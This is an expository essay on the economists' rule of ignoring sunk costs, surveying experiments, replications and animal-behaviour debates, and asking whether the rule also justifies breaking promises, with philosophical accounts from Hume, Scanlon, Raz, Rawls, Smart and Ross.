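# Ignoring sunk costs and keeping commitments

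## Sunk costs, commitments and the rule of ignoring past costs

A sunk cost is a cost that someone has already incurred and cannot recover, whatever she chooses now. A non-refundable train fare is a sunk cost once the traveller has paid it, and so are the years a student has put into a degree she no longer wants. Economists contrast sunk cost with opportunity cost, which depends on a choice still to be made and is the value of the best alternative that choice rules out. If the best alternative to a dull play is dinner with a friend, the opportunity cost of going to the play is the value of that dinner. The price of a non-refundable ticket already bought is a sunk cost, because the money is gone whether the ticket holder goes or stays at home.

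Under the sunk cost rule, which economists also call the bygones principle, sunk costs should make no difference to a present choice. Many people stretch the rule to mean that the past as such should not matter. This broader claim would also apply to promises, contracts and plans, since these too are things an agent did earlier and may now regret. Decision theory, economics and moral philosophy all bear on whether the rule supports this broader claim.

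### A deposit on a resort

*Sunk Costs*, by the philosopher Robert Bass, starts from an example that the psychologist Robyn Dawes gave in 1988. Two people have paid a non-refundable deposit of 100 dollars for a weekend at a resort. Halfway there, both feel slightly ill and out of sorts and would rather spend the weekend at home. But they agree they can't afford to waste 100 dollars. Should they drive on?

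Suppose that the weekend at home is worth 60 dollars to them and the weekend at the resort 20. After subtracting the 100-dollar deposit, their total is -40 if they turn back and -80 if they drive on, so home is better by 40. Without the deposit, the totals are 60 and 20, and home is still better by 40. The gap would be the same for a deposit of any size. They probably feel drawn to the resort because the weekend is a net loss either way, and using the room seems like a way to get something back. But the 20 dollars already includes everything they would get from the room.

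This arithmetic is based on expected utility theory. For each possible outcome of an act, an agent assigns a number for how much she wants it, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. According to the theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest sum.

Bass shows why a sunk cost does not belong in such a calculation by imagining a second couple halfway to the same resort, in the same mood and with the same two weekends ahead of them, who never paid a deposit but had 100 dollars less to begin with. The two couples now have the same assets, preferences and expectations. Dawes's criteria for a rational choice include only current assets, possible consequences and their probabilities, and the couples match on all of these. If one couple should turn back, so should the other. The same argument applies to any sunk cost, because one can always imagine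 someone in the same position who has not incurred it and ask what that person should do.

The twin has to match in every respect that bears on the future, so past spending can still matter indirectly. Suppose a town has spent 10 million dollars on a bridge that will be worth 5 million when finished. If finishing it costs another 3 million, the town should finish, even though the whole bridge is a bad buy at 13 million. If finishing it costs 6 million, the town should stop. The 10 million matters only through its effect on how much work remains. The online essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, which is sceptical of how freely people diagnose the error, adds that switching projects has costs and that persisting with one can be a way of learning. The rule takes these future costs and benefits into account, so continuing with a troubled project does not by itself break the rule.

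### Why economists teach the rule

Heath (1995) traces the rule to one of the most basic principles of economics, that people should decide "on the margin" by weighing future costs against future benefits and taking the action where the benefits most outweigh the costs. Economists teach this because people often argue the opposite, sometimes when large amounts of public money are at stake. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, quote a United States senator who defended a canal project in 1981 because 1.1 billion dollars had already gone into it. They also quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to get a million tons of steel and concrete into the ground before opponents could challenge the licence, since nobody "in their right mind" would stop construction after that. People who treat past spending as a reason to continue are easily exploited by this tactic.

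Ignoring sunk costs can also be profitable. Arkes and Blumer describe how Thomas Edison, whose lamp factory was running below capacity, calculated that he could raise production by 25 per cent while adding only 2 per cent to his costs, because so much of the cost was already sunk. His associates thought it was a very bad idea to sell lamps below their full cost of production, but Edison sold the extra lamps in Europe for much more than they had added to his costs.

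A handy way to apply the rule is the fresh-start test, in which you ask whether you would begin this today if you had no history with it. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes a more vivid version from a blog discussion, in which you pretend to have been teleported into your current situation. Someone teleported into Dawes's car, feeling ill and driving away from a comfortable house towards a booked room, would turn round.

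### How far people honour sunk costs

The philosopher Robert Nozick uses the neutral phrase "honouring a sunk cost" for treating a past expense as a reason to continue, apart from any difference it makes to the future. Arkes and Blumer set out to show that people do this, mostly by giving short stories to college students in Ohio and Oregon.

In the best known of these stories, the reader is president of an airline company that has invested 10 million dollars in developing a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90 per cent complete, another firm starts selling such a plane, which is much faster and far cheaper to run. Asked whether the company should spend the last 10 per cent of the research funds to finish its own plane, 41 of 48 students said yes. Another 60 students read a version with the same rival plane, but in which the company has not yet invested anything and an employee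 proposes spending the last million dollars of its research funds on developing a plane that radar cannot detect. Only 10 said yes.

The second group may have refused because a plane built for one million sounds shoddy, so Arkes and Blumer repeated the question with 10 million. Again, 10 out of 60 were willing to pay. They also asked new groups of students to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The average was 41 when the company had already invested and 34 when it had not. Past spending therefore went with more optimistic forecasts, though Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led to the spending or followed from it. The seven-point difference also seems too small to explain the rise from 17 to 85 per cent in willingness to pay.

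People reading hypothetical stories spend no money of their own, so Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment at the ticket window of the Ohio University theatre. The first 60 people to ask for a season ticket were randomly charged the normal price of 15 dollars or given a discount of 2 or 7 dollars. Everyone had come ready to pay, so the groups should have been equally keen on the plays and differed only in how much they had paid. Arkes and Blumer excluded six buyers who had come as couples and counted the ticket stubs of the other 54. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 in the 2-dollar discount group and 3.29 in the 7-dollar group. Over the last five, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were no longer significant.

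This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The differences in the first half of the season are significant at the usual 5 per cent level only on one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Over the whole season, the discount had no significant effect. A discount of 7 dollars also had no more effect than a discount of 2 dollars, which is odd if the size of the sunk cost caused the effect.

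Teaching people about sunk costs does not seem to help much. In another of Arkes and Blumer's questions, someone has bought two non-refundable ski trips for the same weekend, one for 100 dollars and a more enjoyable one for 50, and must choose between them. In the first group, 33 of 61 students chose the 100-dollar trip. Arkes and Blumer later gave the question in class to 61 economics students who had learned about sunk costs from their textbook and lectures that semester. Twenty chose the 100-dollar trip, about the same share as among psychology students who had never taken economics (22 of 61).

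Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, offers one explanation for why people count sunk costs. In the theory, each further loss hurts less than the one before. The economist Richard Thaler applied it to a ticket holder deciding whether to go out to a game in a snowstorm. Suppose the pain of a loss is its square root, the ticket cost 9, the snowstorm is as bad as losing 16, and the game gives pleasure of 4. A fan with a free ticket is indifferent, since the pleasure of 4 exactly offsets the storm's pain of 4. A fan who paid still feels the loss of 9, so staying home leaves her at -3. Going merges the two losses into one of 25, whose pain is 5, and the pleasure of 4 brings her to -1, so she goes. In Dawes's sum the past loss took the same amount off both options and so cancelled, but here it takes 3 off staying home and only 1 off going,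 because the pain of losses doesn't simply add up. Arkes and Blumer thought the underlying motive was simpler, the wish not to appear wasteful.

### The replication record

The effect also appears in later questionnaire studies. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) pooled 100 effect sizes from research going back to 1976 and found an average of 0.496, so a larger sunk cost shifted people towards the option they had paid for by about half a standard deviation. The average was 0.581 for using things already bought, like the theatre tickets, and 0.443 for putting more money into unfinished projects, like the plane, a difference that could be due to chance. For things already bought, the effect faded as time passed after the payment, which fits the results from the second half of the theatre season. Economic training again made no reliable difference.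 But the results varied far more than sampling error would produce, and most of the studies used hypothetical scenarios.

The evidence from real purchases is more mixed. *Tuition Fees as a Commitment Device* (Ketel, Linde and colleagues, 2014) reviews three field experiments in developing countries. People who pay more for a thing may simply want it more, so in two of the experiments buyers first agreed to a price and then got a surprise discount. Among about 1,000 households in Zambia, those who ended up paying more for a water purifier were no more likely to use it. Paying more for mosquito nets in Kenya did not significantly raise their use either. In Ecuador, however, children who got free school uniforms attended school less, as the sunk cost effect would predict. The uniforms were worth close to 25 dollars, whereas the Zambian and Kenyan buyers paid less than one dollar.

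Ketel and colleagues therefore tested larger sums. Students at four Dutch universities who had signed up for extra tutorials costing 60 to 75 euros drew an envelope that gave them no discount, 10 euros off, all but 10 euros off, or the whole course free. The published version, *Tuition fees and sunk-cost effects* (2016), reports no support in the full sample for an effect on attendance or performance. Higher fees did raise attendance among the 45 per cent of students whom the researchers classed as prone to sunk costs. They classed students by asking whether they would finish a bottle of juice they disliked if it had cost more. Since the students answered that question after the experiment had begun, the subgroup result is suggestive at best.

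Direct replications have also had mixed results. Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, found support for Thaler's snowstorm prediction but not for his companion case, in which a club member keeps playing with a sore elbow because he has paid his fees. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, reproduced two of three older findings about people's reluctance to appear wasteful; in the third study, their check showed that the manipulation had not worked as expected. The record is worse for investments of effort without money. Cunha and Caldieraro (2009) reported a sunk-cost effect for such investments in *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, but a later researcher tried three times to reproduce it and failed each time.

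People readily say they would honour a sunk cost, but how often they do so in real choices is much less certain. The rule of ignoring past costs doesn't depend on how often they do, since it concerns what people should do.

### Commitments and the ropes that hold them

A commitment is an earlier intention, promise, contract or threat whose point is to settle what the agent does later. (Psychologists also speak of "escalation of commitment", which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it, as Barry Staw's business students did in a 1976 experiment. That is a different thing.)

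Commitments differ mainly in who else has a stake in them. If a woman decides on Sunday to go running on Wednesday, she has a private intention, which she can drop without asking anyone. If she promises a friend to run with him, she is a promisor and he is the promisee. He can release her from the promise, but she can't release herself, and in the meantime he may turn down other plans because he expects her to keep it. Whatever a promisee spends, does or gives up because of a promise is his reliance. A contract is an agreement that the courts will enforce, so someone who breaks it may have to pay damages. Unlike a promisee, the target of a threat would be glad to see it dropped, and carrying out a threat usually hurts the person who made it too.

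Each of these differs from a precommitment, which is a step taken now that removes a later option, makes it less attractive, or otherwise secures a later choice. Homer's Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, and still get home. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to ignore any signal to let him go. When the song begins, he begs for release, and the crew keep rowing. His commitment is the plan to sail past, and the rope is a precommitment. He could have had the plan without the rope, but then he would have had to decide while hearing the song whether to stick to it.

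Commitments backed by a constraint or a penalty pose no difficulty for the rule of ignoring sunk costs. A physical restraint, a court's penalty or a friend's anger changes what the agent can do or what will follow if she does it, and expected utility theory takes both into account. A prepaid tuition fee is a more unusual commitment device, because it can bind only a student who honours sunk costs. The hard case is a commitment with no such constraint or consequence, such as a promise whose benefits the promisor has already received and whose breach nobody will ever discover.

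Bass points out that his comparison of the two couples also applies to promises. Suppose two agents have the same assets, preferences and expectations, but only one has made a promise. Expected utility theory prescribes the same act for both, so the promise makes no difference, just as the deposit made none. Yet very few people think it irrational to keep a promise, and most would say that having made it is part of the reason for keeping it. Does the rule of ignoring past costs also require an agent to ignore her commitments?

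## How the rule is stretched to justify breaking a promise

The reasoning that leads from the sunk cost rule to a broken promise goes in small steps, and the first few are correct. Suppose a friend spent last Saturday helping you move house, and in return you promised to help her move this Saturday. Now it is raining and you would rather stay in. You might argue like this:

1. Nothing I do now can change the past.
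2. So a cost I have paid and can't get back is the same whichever option I choose.
3. A cost that is the same for every option should not affect my choice.
4. So I should ignore past costs.
5. So I should ignore the past and look only at what lies ahead.
6. My promise, and the Saturday my friend gave up for me, lie in the past.
7. So my promise gives me no reason now to do what I promised.

The first four lines are the sunk cost rule and the usual reason for it. The rest of the argument reaches its conclusion through three separate mistakes, and the fresh-start test adds a fourth by seeming to confirm that conclusion.

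The wording of the fifth line is common. Walton, in *The Sunk Costs Fallacy or Argument from Waste*, describes an economist who would tell someone with a failing investment to "ignore the past, because that cannot be changed". This is harmless as advice about investments, since the only past fact tempting the investor to continue is how much she has put in. It is much more harmful when someone applies it to a promise, because the promise itself was made in the past.

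### What the arithmetic proves

Call the acts now open to an agent a, b and so on. Let v(a) be the value of everything that would follow from doing a, and let s be the sunk cost. The total for a is

u(a) = v(a) − s

and the difference between two acts is

u(a) − u(b) = [v(a) − s] − [v(b) − s] = v(a) − v(b).

The sunk cost cancels, as the resort deposit did, so the same act comes out best whether or not the agent subtracts s. This is also true under uncertainty, because if a could lead to several outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, subtracting s from the value of each outcome lowers the expected value by s(p₁ + p₂ + …), which equals s since the probabilities add up to 1.

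The proof requires only that s be the same number for every act, not that s lie in the past. In one of Walton's cases, Bill borrows money for a widget-making machine that he can't resell, and then sales disappoint. Suppose the factory earns 100 a month, costs 80 to run, and leaves Bill owing 30 a month on the loan. He loses 10 a month with the factory open, but he would lose 30 if he closed it, because he would still owe the loan payments. He should therefore keep it open. The repayments don't affect the choice, even though they are all in the future.

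### Two farmers at harvest

In *Of the obligation of promises*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume describes two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would profit from working together on one field today and the other tomorrow. But neither feels any kindness towards the other, and both know it.

Suppose a farmer gains 10 from being helped and loses 3 by helping. If both farmers help, each ends up with 7. Now suppose the early farmer, whose corn is ripe today, has been helped. Tomorrow he can help his neighbour and lose 3, or stay at home and lose nothing. He keeps the 10 he has already gained either way, so he compares -3 with 0 and stays at home. The late farmer can see this coming and doesn't help today. Each works alone and, in Hume's telling, loses his harvest, so each gets 0 instead of 7.

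The early farmer's arithmetic is correct. It is the same proof with the sign changed, since a benefit already received adds 10 to both options and cancels just as a cost would. He has shown that the extra corn in his barn gives him no reason to go out, but he hasn't ruled out other reasons to go.

Hume thought that people invented promises to deal with this difficulty. Two people who swap goods on the spot don't need to trust each other, but people who exchange labour at different times do. A resolution to help binds no one, so people adopted a form of words, and anyone who uses it both expresses a resolution and accepts that others will never trust him again if he doesn't carry it out. Suppose the early farmer has promised to help, and would lose next year's exchange, worth 7, if he broke his word. He would lose only 3 by helping, so he helps. A farmer who looks only at the future can therefore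 have good reason to keep his promise if others would find out that he broke it.

### From past costs to the whole past

The proof that agents should ignore past costs doesn't justify ignoring the past in general. It covers only a number that the agent subtracts from every option, and a promise isn't such a number.

Suppose you borrowed 50 dollars from Anna yesterday, and today you have 50 dollars that you could give to her or to Ben. Your choice can't change the loan, just as it can't change a past deposit. Yet paying Anna settles a debt, while paying Ben gives him a present. The value of an act may depend on the history h as well as on the act itself, so the difference in value between acts a and b is v(a, h) − v(b, h). A constant added to both values cancels in this difference, but a past fact that affects the two values differently does not, even though the fact is the same whichever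 act you choose.

The loan may matter only because Anna will be annoyed or will refuse to lend again, but that argument assumes that only future consequences can give anyone a reason to act. Bass's comparison between agents with and without a promise makes the same assumption, because it treats two agents as alike whenever they match in everything that bears on the future. Anyone who accepts the assumption must accept the sunk cost rule, but a person can agree that constants cancel and still think that a debt or a promise is a reason in its own right. Bass himself suspects that the theory is incomplete. The algebra behind the sunk cost rule is certain, but someone who cites the rule to justify breaking a promise also relies on the much more doubtful claim that only future consequences are reasons.

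Walton also conflates past costs with past events, but he does so in defense of some sunk cost arguments. He finds it plausible that a precommitment is a kind of sunk cost argument, since a legislature that follows its own earlier laws seems to be acting on what it has already invested. Because precommitment can be rational, he concludes that the sunk cost argument isn't always a fallacy. But a legislature that has bound itself by law faces different options or penalties from one that hasn't, and it can respect those limits without treating any past expense as a reason.

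### Whose costs they are

In the standard examples of sunk costs, whoever makes the choice also paid. The couple in the car paid the deposit, and the town paid for the bridge. With a promise, the promisor makes the choice, but the promisee has often borne the sunk cost.

Suppose you promise to lend a neighbour your van on Saturday. Relying on this, she pays 200 dollars for a storage unit that she can't cancel. With the van, she can save furniture that is worth 300 dollars to her and that she would otherwise have to throw away. On Saturday morning her 200 dollars are gone whatever you do, but whether she keeps the furniture still depends on you. She may also have passed up a hire van that another customer has since taken, in which case your refusal leaves her worse off than if you had never offered. Saying that she has spent the money either way would be true, but it would leave out most of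 what she stands to lose.

The sunk cost rule is still useful to her, because if the van doesn't come, she should disregard the 200 dollars when she decides what to do next. That is good advice from a friend, but it sounds different coming from the person who let her down. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* has an epigraph from Khieu Samphan, the Khmer Rouge head of state: "It is time to let bygones be bygones." In economics, the bygones principle is about how people should treat their own past costs. It doesn't entitle anyone to have others overlook the losses he has caused them.

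Nor does looking ahead explain why Hume's early farmer stays at home. Suppose he ignored the past entirely but cared as much about his neighbour's harvest as about his own comfort. He would go out and help, since his neighbour would gain 10 and he would lose only 3. He stays at home because he counts only his own future. (A farmer who cared equally about everyone would also help a neighbour who had never helped him, so his concern for others doesn't yet give the promise any weight of its own.)

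### What nobody can undo but someone can repay

People who say that what is done is done tend to move from "no one can undo this" to "it makes no difference what I do now", which is a different claim. If a friend spent a Saturday carrying your boxes, you can still spend one helping her, even though no one can give her that day back. A driver who has dented a parked car can't undo the collision, but whether he leaves his phone number matters a great deal to the owner.

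The clearest difference between the resort deposit and the promise is that keeping the promise benefits someone else. Driving on to the resort repays nobody, because the hotel keeps the 100 dollars either way, and the couple have a worse weekend. If you help your friend move, she gets something in return for what she gave, she can go on trusting you, and she isn't left stranded with her furniture. These benefits depend on whether you keep the promise, so they don't cancel out when you compare the two choices.

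It isn't clear that the promisee's cost is sunk when the promisor comes to decide, because the promisor may be able to make good a cost that the promisee can't recover alone. After a day in his neighbour's field, the late farmer can't get a return on his labour by himself, but the early farmer can give him one by working in his field in turn. If the early farmer stays at home and then calls his neighbour's labour a sunk cost, he is describing a loss he caused.

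### The fresh-start test and half-finished exchanges

The fresh-start test (would you begin this today?) works well for projects. Another of Walton's cases shows why. Hillary has paid for half of a canal and must decide whether to finish it. An economist would say that Hillary should finish it only if it would be worth finishing if the first half were a natural feature of the landscape, because the two situations are alike in every relevant way. Water will flow through the first half either way, so it doesn't matter how it was made.

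A half-performed exchange, unlike a half-dug canal, can't exist without a history. If we ignore the history of Hume's farmers and consider only whether one of them would begin helping today, he is deciding whether to spend a day bringing in a stranger's corn for nothing, and he wouldn't. By the same test, a borrower wouldn't repay a loan, and a builder who cashed the cheque but has been slow to start wouldn't do the job. Someone teleported to a restaurant table with an empty plate and a bill for 40 dollars has no reason to pay, but the diner who ate the meal does.

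The test fails whenever one side of an exchange performs first, because the other side then still has to do its part and has nothing more to gain from the exchange itself. Whoever performs second will always say that he wouldn't begin now, however fair the bargain was and however much he gained from it. Since the test gives the same answer for every such debt, it can't help anyone decide which debts to pay. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes a blog commenter for the teleporting version, who claims that "anything else is the sunk cost fallacy". By that reasoning, it would be a fallacy to pay for a restaurant meal after eating it.

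Asking whether you would enter the whole exchange again, both halves included, doesn't show whether you are obligated either. The early farmer would enter his again, since 10 minus 3 leaves him 7. But a builder who quoted too low a price wouldn't sign the same contract again, and he still owes his client a house.

The original test is still useful when a project and an obligation are mixed together. An employee who wouldn't take her present job if someone offered it to her today should probably start looking for another, but the test doesn't show whether she should work the month's notice she agreed to.

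### Who deserts a brood

Biologists have argued over past investment in animals, which make no promises, so their debate makes it easier to see what the sunk cost rule alone implies about leaving a partner. In his 1972 essay *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection*, Robert Trivers considered two birds raising a brood together. He defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that improves its chance of survival and reduces the parent's ability to invest in others. He graphed each parent's total investment over time and concluded that the parent who has invested less so far is "theoretically tempted to desert", because that parent loses less if the whole brood dies. A male who leaves straight after mating has invested almost nothing, and the female may raise some of the young alone. Trivers explained that he used the language of strategy and decision only for convenience,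 and that his claim was about which behaviour natural selection would favour.

In 1976 Richard Dawkins and T. R. Carlisle objected that Trivers was making the same mistake as the British and French governments, which kept paying for the supersonic airliner Concorde after its commercial prospects had collapsed. Biologists have called this the Concorde fallacy ever since. Kokko and Jennions (2008), in *Parental investment, sexual selection and sex ratios*, repeat one of Dawkins and Carlisle's examples. A female has a newborn child and a newborn brother, and is equally related to both. She has invested far more in the child, but if the future benefits of caring for each are identical, natural selection does not favour preferring one to the other. This is the same kind of comparison as Bass's two couples on the road. Kokko and Jennions add that a parent's total investment in a brood can only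 grow, so a parent who decided by that total alone would never leave.

Dawkins and Brockmann (1980) gave the corrected prediction that selection most favours desertion by whichever parent has the most to gain in the future by leaving, regardless of who has invested more. Trivers had himself mentioned some of the future factors, including the chances of breeding with someone else and the amount of care still to come.

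*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a 1991 experiment in which Maestripieri and Alleva separated the effects of past effort and current litter size in mice. They measured how fiercely mothers defended their litters against an intruding male on the eighth day of nursing. Some mothers had nursed four pups from the start, while others had nursed eight until the researchers removed four a few hours before the test. These two groups defended their litters about equally, although one had cared for twice as many pups. Mothers who still had eight pups fought harder than either group. Defending a litter isn't the same as staying with a mate, but the result is what one would expect if defense depends on the pups still in the nest rather than the effort already spent.

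Past investment can still be a good guide to the future. In *Parental investment decision rules and the Concorde fallacy* (1985), Sargent and Gross pointed out that if reproducing now reduces an animal's ability to reproduce later, past investment and expected benefits are necessarily correlated. Coleman and Gross explained why in *Parental Investment Theory* (1991). If a bird has a fixed amount of effort for her lifetime, whatever she uses on this brood is no longer available for later ones. Suppose two birds are each sitting on two eggs, but one started with four and has put more effort into incubating them. She has less left for future broods, so her present eggs are worth more to her relative to those broods, and she should defend them harder. Coleman and Gross concluded that biologists should stop accusing animals of the Concorde fallacy whenever past investment affects their behaviour.

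The mice don't fit this prediction very well, since mothers who had nursed eight pups did not defend the remaining four any harder. Perhaps eight days of extra nursing was too small a drain to show. Coleman and Gross argue that past effort matters because of what it leaves for later, not because sunk costs are reasons in themselves. Money spent on a bridge likewise matters because of how much building remains. Kokko and Jennions accept this too, but they doubt that it explains why females usually provide more care. Producing eggs may well leave a female in poorer condition than the male, which would make further care harder on her.

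The same reasoning accounts for what Trivers called the "cruel bind". When both parents have brought the young close to independence, one of them may leave because the other will probably finish raising them. Trivers illustrated this with two neighbouring pairs of wrens whose young left the nest at the same time. Neither pair could tell its own young from the others, so both fed all six. Then one pair left to raise another brood, and the other went on feeding them alone. Trivers wrote that the abandoned parent has invested too much to leave. Past costs aren't needed to explain why it stays, however, because nearly grown young need only a little more care, whereas a new brood needs care from the start.

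Walton quotes a passage in which Dawkins wonders whether females could prevent desertion by making males invest a great deal of time and energy in a long courtship before mating. Dawkins adds that a male will have little temptation to leave if he knows that any other female would also make him wait. The male stays to avoid another long courtship, so if other females would accept him at once, the time he has already spent would not keep him from leaving.

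## Whether a past promise is itself a reason to act

The reasons to keep a promise usually lie in the future, because breaking it would let someone down or make them trust the promiser less. To find out whether the promise itself is also a reason, we need a case in which every future consequence favours breaking it. Bass argues that in such a case, the standard argument against honouring sunk costs leaves no reason to keep the promise.

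### Twins who differ only in a promise

Bass reuses his comparison of the two couples on the road to the resort, which rests on the premise that only the chooser's present wants, assets and expectations matter. Steele (1996), who defends the sunk cost rule, likewise counts only costs that the chooser can still avoid. If the premise makes the deposit irrelevant, it also makes a promise irrelevant when the promise is the only difference between two choosers. If the couple who drive on to the resort are irrational, so is someone who keeps her word when an otherwise identical person who had made no promise would have no reason to do the same thing.

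Bass imagines that you have promised to take in a neighbour's mail while he is away, but then you fall ill and fetching it takes more effort. If you leave the mail, your neighbour will be mildly annoyed, but you will feel slightly better for staying in bed, and the two considerations exactly balance. Expected utility theory gives the promise itself no weight, so it implies that you may as well toss a coin. Bass finds this hard to believe. Fetching the mail would leave you no worse off overall, so even the slightest weight on the promise would settle the matter.

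Your twin in this story never promised anything but faces the same mild annoyance, perhaps because her neighbour misheard her and left before she could correct him. Her choice is evenly balanced too. Most people would say you have a reason to get out of bed that she doesn't.

The conflict is sharper when keeping the promise means giving something up. Bass mentions deathbed promises that nobody but the promisor knows about once the promisee has died. Suppose a woman promises her dying uncle that she will scatter his ashes on a hill he loved. The trip would take a day, and after the funeral it occurs to her that she could scatter them in the garden instead. Nobody would be disappointed or trust her less if she did. If she would rather have the day to herself, expected utility theory implies that she should use the garden. Yet Bass suspects that most people, including most who accept the theory,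 take deathbed promises especially seriously and would be very reluctant to break one for a small gain.

### Being a promise-keeper as an asset

A defender of the theory could reply that the niece has overlooked something she owns. She may value being a person who keeps her promises, and she would lose that by using the garden. A twin who had promised nothing could use the garden without losing it. The two women then no longer have the same assets, so the argument that they should act alike fails. (She can't say that she values being a promise-keeper only because she would regret losing it. As Bass points out, she would have nothing to regret unless she already valued it for some other reason.)

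Bass distrusts this reply. It looks like a trick, since it redescribes a past difference as a difference in present assets. It also works just as well for the couple on the road, who can say that they value being people who honour sunk costs and would lose this by turning back. Expected utility theory places no limits on what people may want, so it gives no ground for accepting the niece's asset and rejecting theirs.

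The same problem arises without any talk of assets. Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, imagines that you have paid 120 dollars to see one band when someone gives you a free ticket to see another band, which you like more, on the same night. Considering only the concerts themselves, you prefer the second. But you might also prefer using the ticket you bought to wasting it, strongly enough that you would rather go to the first. These preferences are consistent, and for someone who has them the first concert has the higher utility. So a theory that requires only consistent preferences gives no grounds for criticising even the textbook case of honouring sunk costs.

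Bass sees four ways to respond to his argument. Someone might find a difference between promises and sunk costs that expected utility theory can account for, but he has very little hope of that. We could accept the appeal to assets in both cases, which would preserve the reason to keep promises but also make it rational to honour sunk costs. We could reject it in both, but then nobody would have a reason to keep a promise unless she would have had reason to do the same thing without promising. Bass prefers to conclude that the theory is incomplete and needs a richer account of what makes a choice rational.

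Following the philosopher John Broome, Kauppinen holds that it is irrational to prefer one option to another unless they differ in some good or bad respect. The 120 dollars are gone either way, so using the ticket adds nothing good to a worse concert, and you have no grounds for caring whether you use it. Kauppinen doesn't discuss promises, but we can apply the same test to them by asking whether there is anything good about taking the ashes to the hill, or bad about using the garden, if nobody will ever know. Bass suspects that a complete theory of rational choice would have to include an account of which goals are better to have, and so would cover some of what people usually leave to moral philosophy. Moral philosophers have given several accounts of what is wrong with breaking a promise as such.

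### What a promise has that a payment lacks

Perhaps the most obvious difference between a promise and a sunk cost is that a promise is made to someone. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that a promisee has a claim on the promisor. Suppose you deliberately lead a neighbour to expect that you will take in his mail, you know that he wants to be sure of it, and you both understand what you are doing. Under Scanlon's principle, you must then take in the mail unless the neighbour releases you or you have some special justification. Scanlon thinks nobody could reasonably reject this principle, because people have strong reasons to want assurances they can rely on, and anyone who finds the burden too heavy can avoid it by not giving the assurance.

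No one has a claim like this on the couple in the car, who need nobody's permission to go home.

The deathbed promise is harder for Scanlon, because it isn't clear that a dead person can have a claim. He could answer that the uncle wanted his ashes to go to the hill, not just to die believing that they would, and that his niece assured him they would go there. But this will not convince anyone who thinks that nothing can wrong the dead. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace raise a different difficulty in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003). Your neighbour can be sure of you only if he thinks you will have a reason to fetch the mail even when you no longer feel like it. That reason is supposed to be your obligation. But on Scanlon's account you have no obligation until you have made your neighbour sure, so the explanation seems circular.

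Joseph Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) instead examines how a promise affects the promisor's reasoning. It distinguishes ordinary reasons for and against an act from exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one example, Colin has promised his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when making decisions about the boy's education. If Colin pays for an expensive school, he won't be able to leave his job and write a book. This is still a reason against the school, and without the promise it might have decided the matter, but he should now disregard it.

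On Raz's view, a promise to do something is both a reason to do it and a reason to disregard some of the considerations against it. In the mail case, your comfort exactly balanced your neighbour's annoyance, but you had said you would fetch the mail whether or not you felt like it, so a little discomfort shouldn't have counted. A dangerous fever would still count, because few promises exclude every reason against keeping them. Someone who buys a concert ticket hasn't told anyone that she will disregard how tired she is on the night, so she can give her tiredness its full weight.

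One could object that a promise is just a heavy reason. It outweighs small inconveniences and gives way to large ones, as we would expect if it excluded nothing. Raz also needs to explain how saying a few words can give anyone an exclusionary reason. In *Promises and Obligations* (1977), he answers that it is valuable for people to be able to create special bonds with each other by binding themselves. This gives the niece a reason to keep her promise even if no one would find out she had broken it, but only if a bond with her uncle can continue after his death.

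John Rawls explains promises by the rules of a practice. In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), he imagines a baseball batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole. The batter would seem not to understand the game. He might have good arguments for changing the rules, but they wouldn't entitle him to a fourth strike under the current ones. Promising also has rules, which are meant to stop the promisor from deciding afresh when the time comes. The practice allows some excuses for breaking a promise, but not that breaking it turned out to be slightly better.

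Like Hume, Rawls thinks that the words "I promise" bind people only because of a shared convention. But Hume's farmer kept his word so that others would deal with him again, and the niece has no such motive. Rawls gives her a different one in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). If she willingly uses a fair practice that works because other people keep to its rules, fairness requires her to keep to them too. Hotels also have practices, but none of them obliges a guest to sleep in a room because she has paid for it.

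J. J. C. Smart objected to this account because he thought that keeping a rule when breaking it would do more good was mere "rule worship". Scanlon objected that the account misidentifies who is wronged. If the niece uses the garden, she has let down her uncle, and it would be odd to say that she has mainly been unfair to everyone else who makes promises.

### Promises judged by their consequences

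Act-consequentialists hold that the right act is whichever has the best consequences, counting everyone's good. They can accept Bass's argument and conclude that a past promise is not itself a reason to act. But they still count all the effects of breaking a promise on the promisee, on anyone who relied on it, and on people's willingness to trust each other. In ordinary life, those effects are usually enough reason to keep a promise.

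Smart's *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956) discusses a deathbed promise. A man dying on a desert island gets his companion to promise to give the man's gold to a jockey club in South Australia. The companion is rescued, but gives the gold to a hospital that badly needs an X-ray machine. Since nobody else knows about the promise, breaking it doesn't make anyone less willing to trust promises. Smart thought it would be heartless to deny that the companion did the right thing.

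Many people who think that promises matter in themselves would agree with Smart about the hospital. An X-ray machine does so much more good than a gift to a jockey club that Scanlon could call the difference a special justification for breaking the promise, and Raz could say that the promise didn't exclude reasons of that kind. A case with nearly even stakes is a better test. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross supposed that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the promisee, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, with everything else equal. Act-consequentialism implies that the promisor should break her promise for one extra unit of good, but Ross did not believe that this was her duty.

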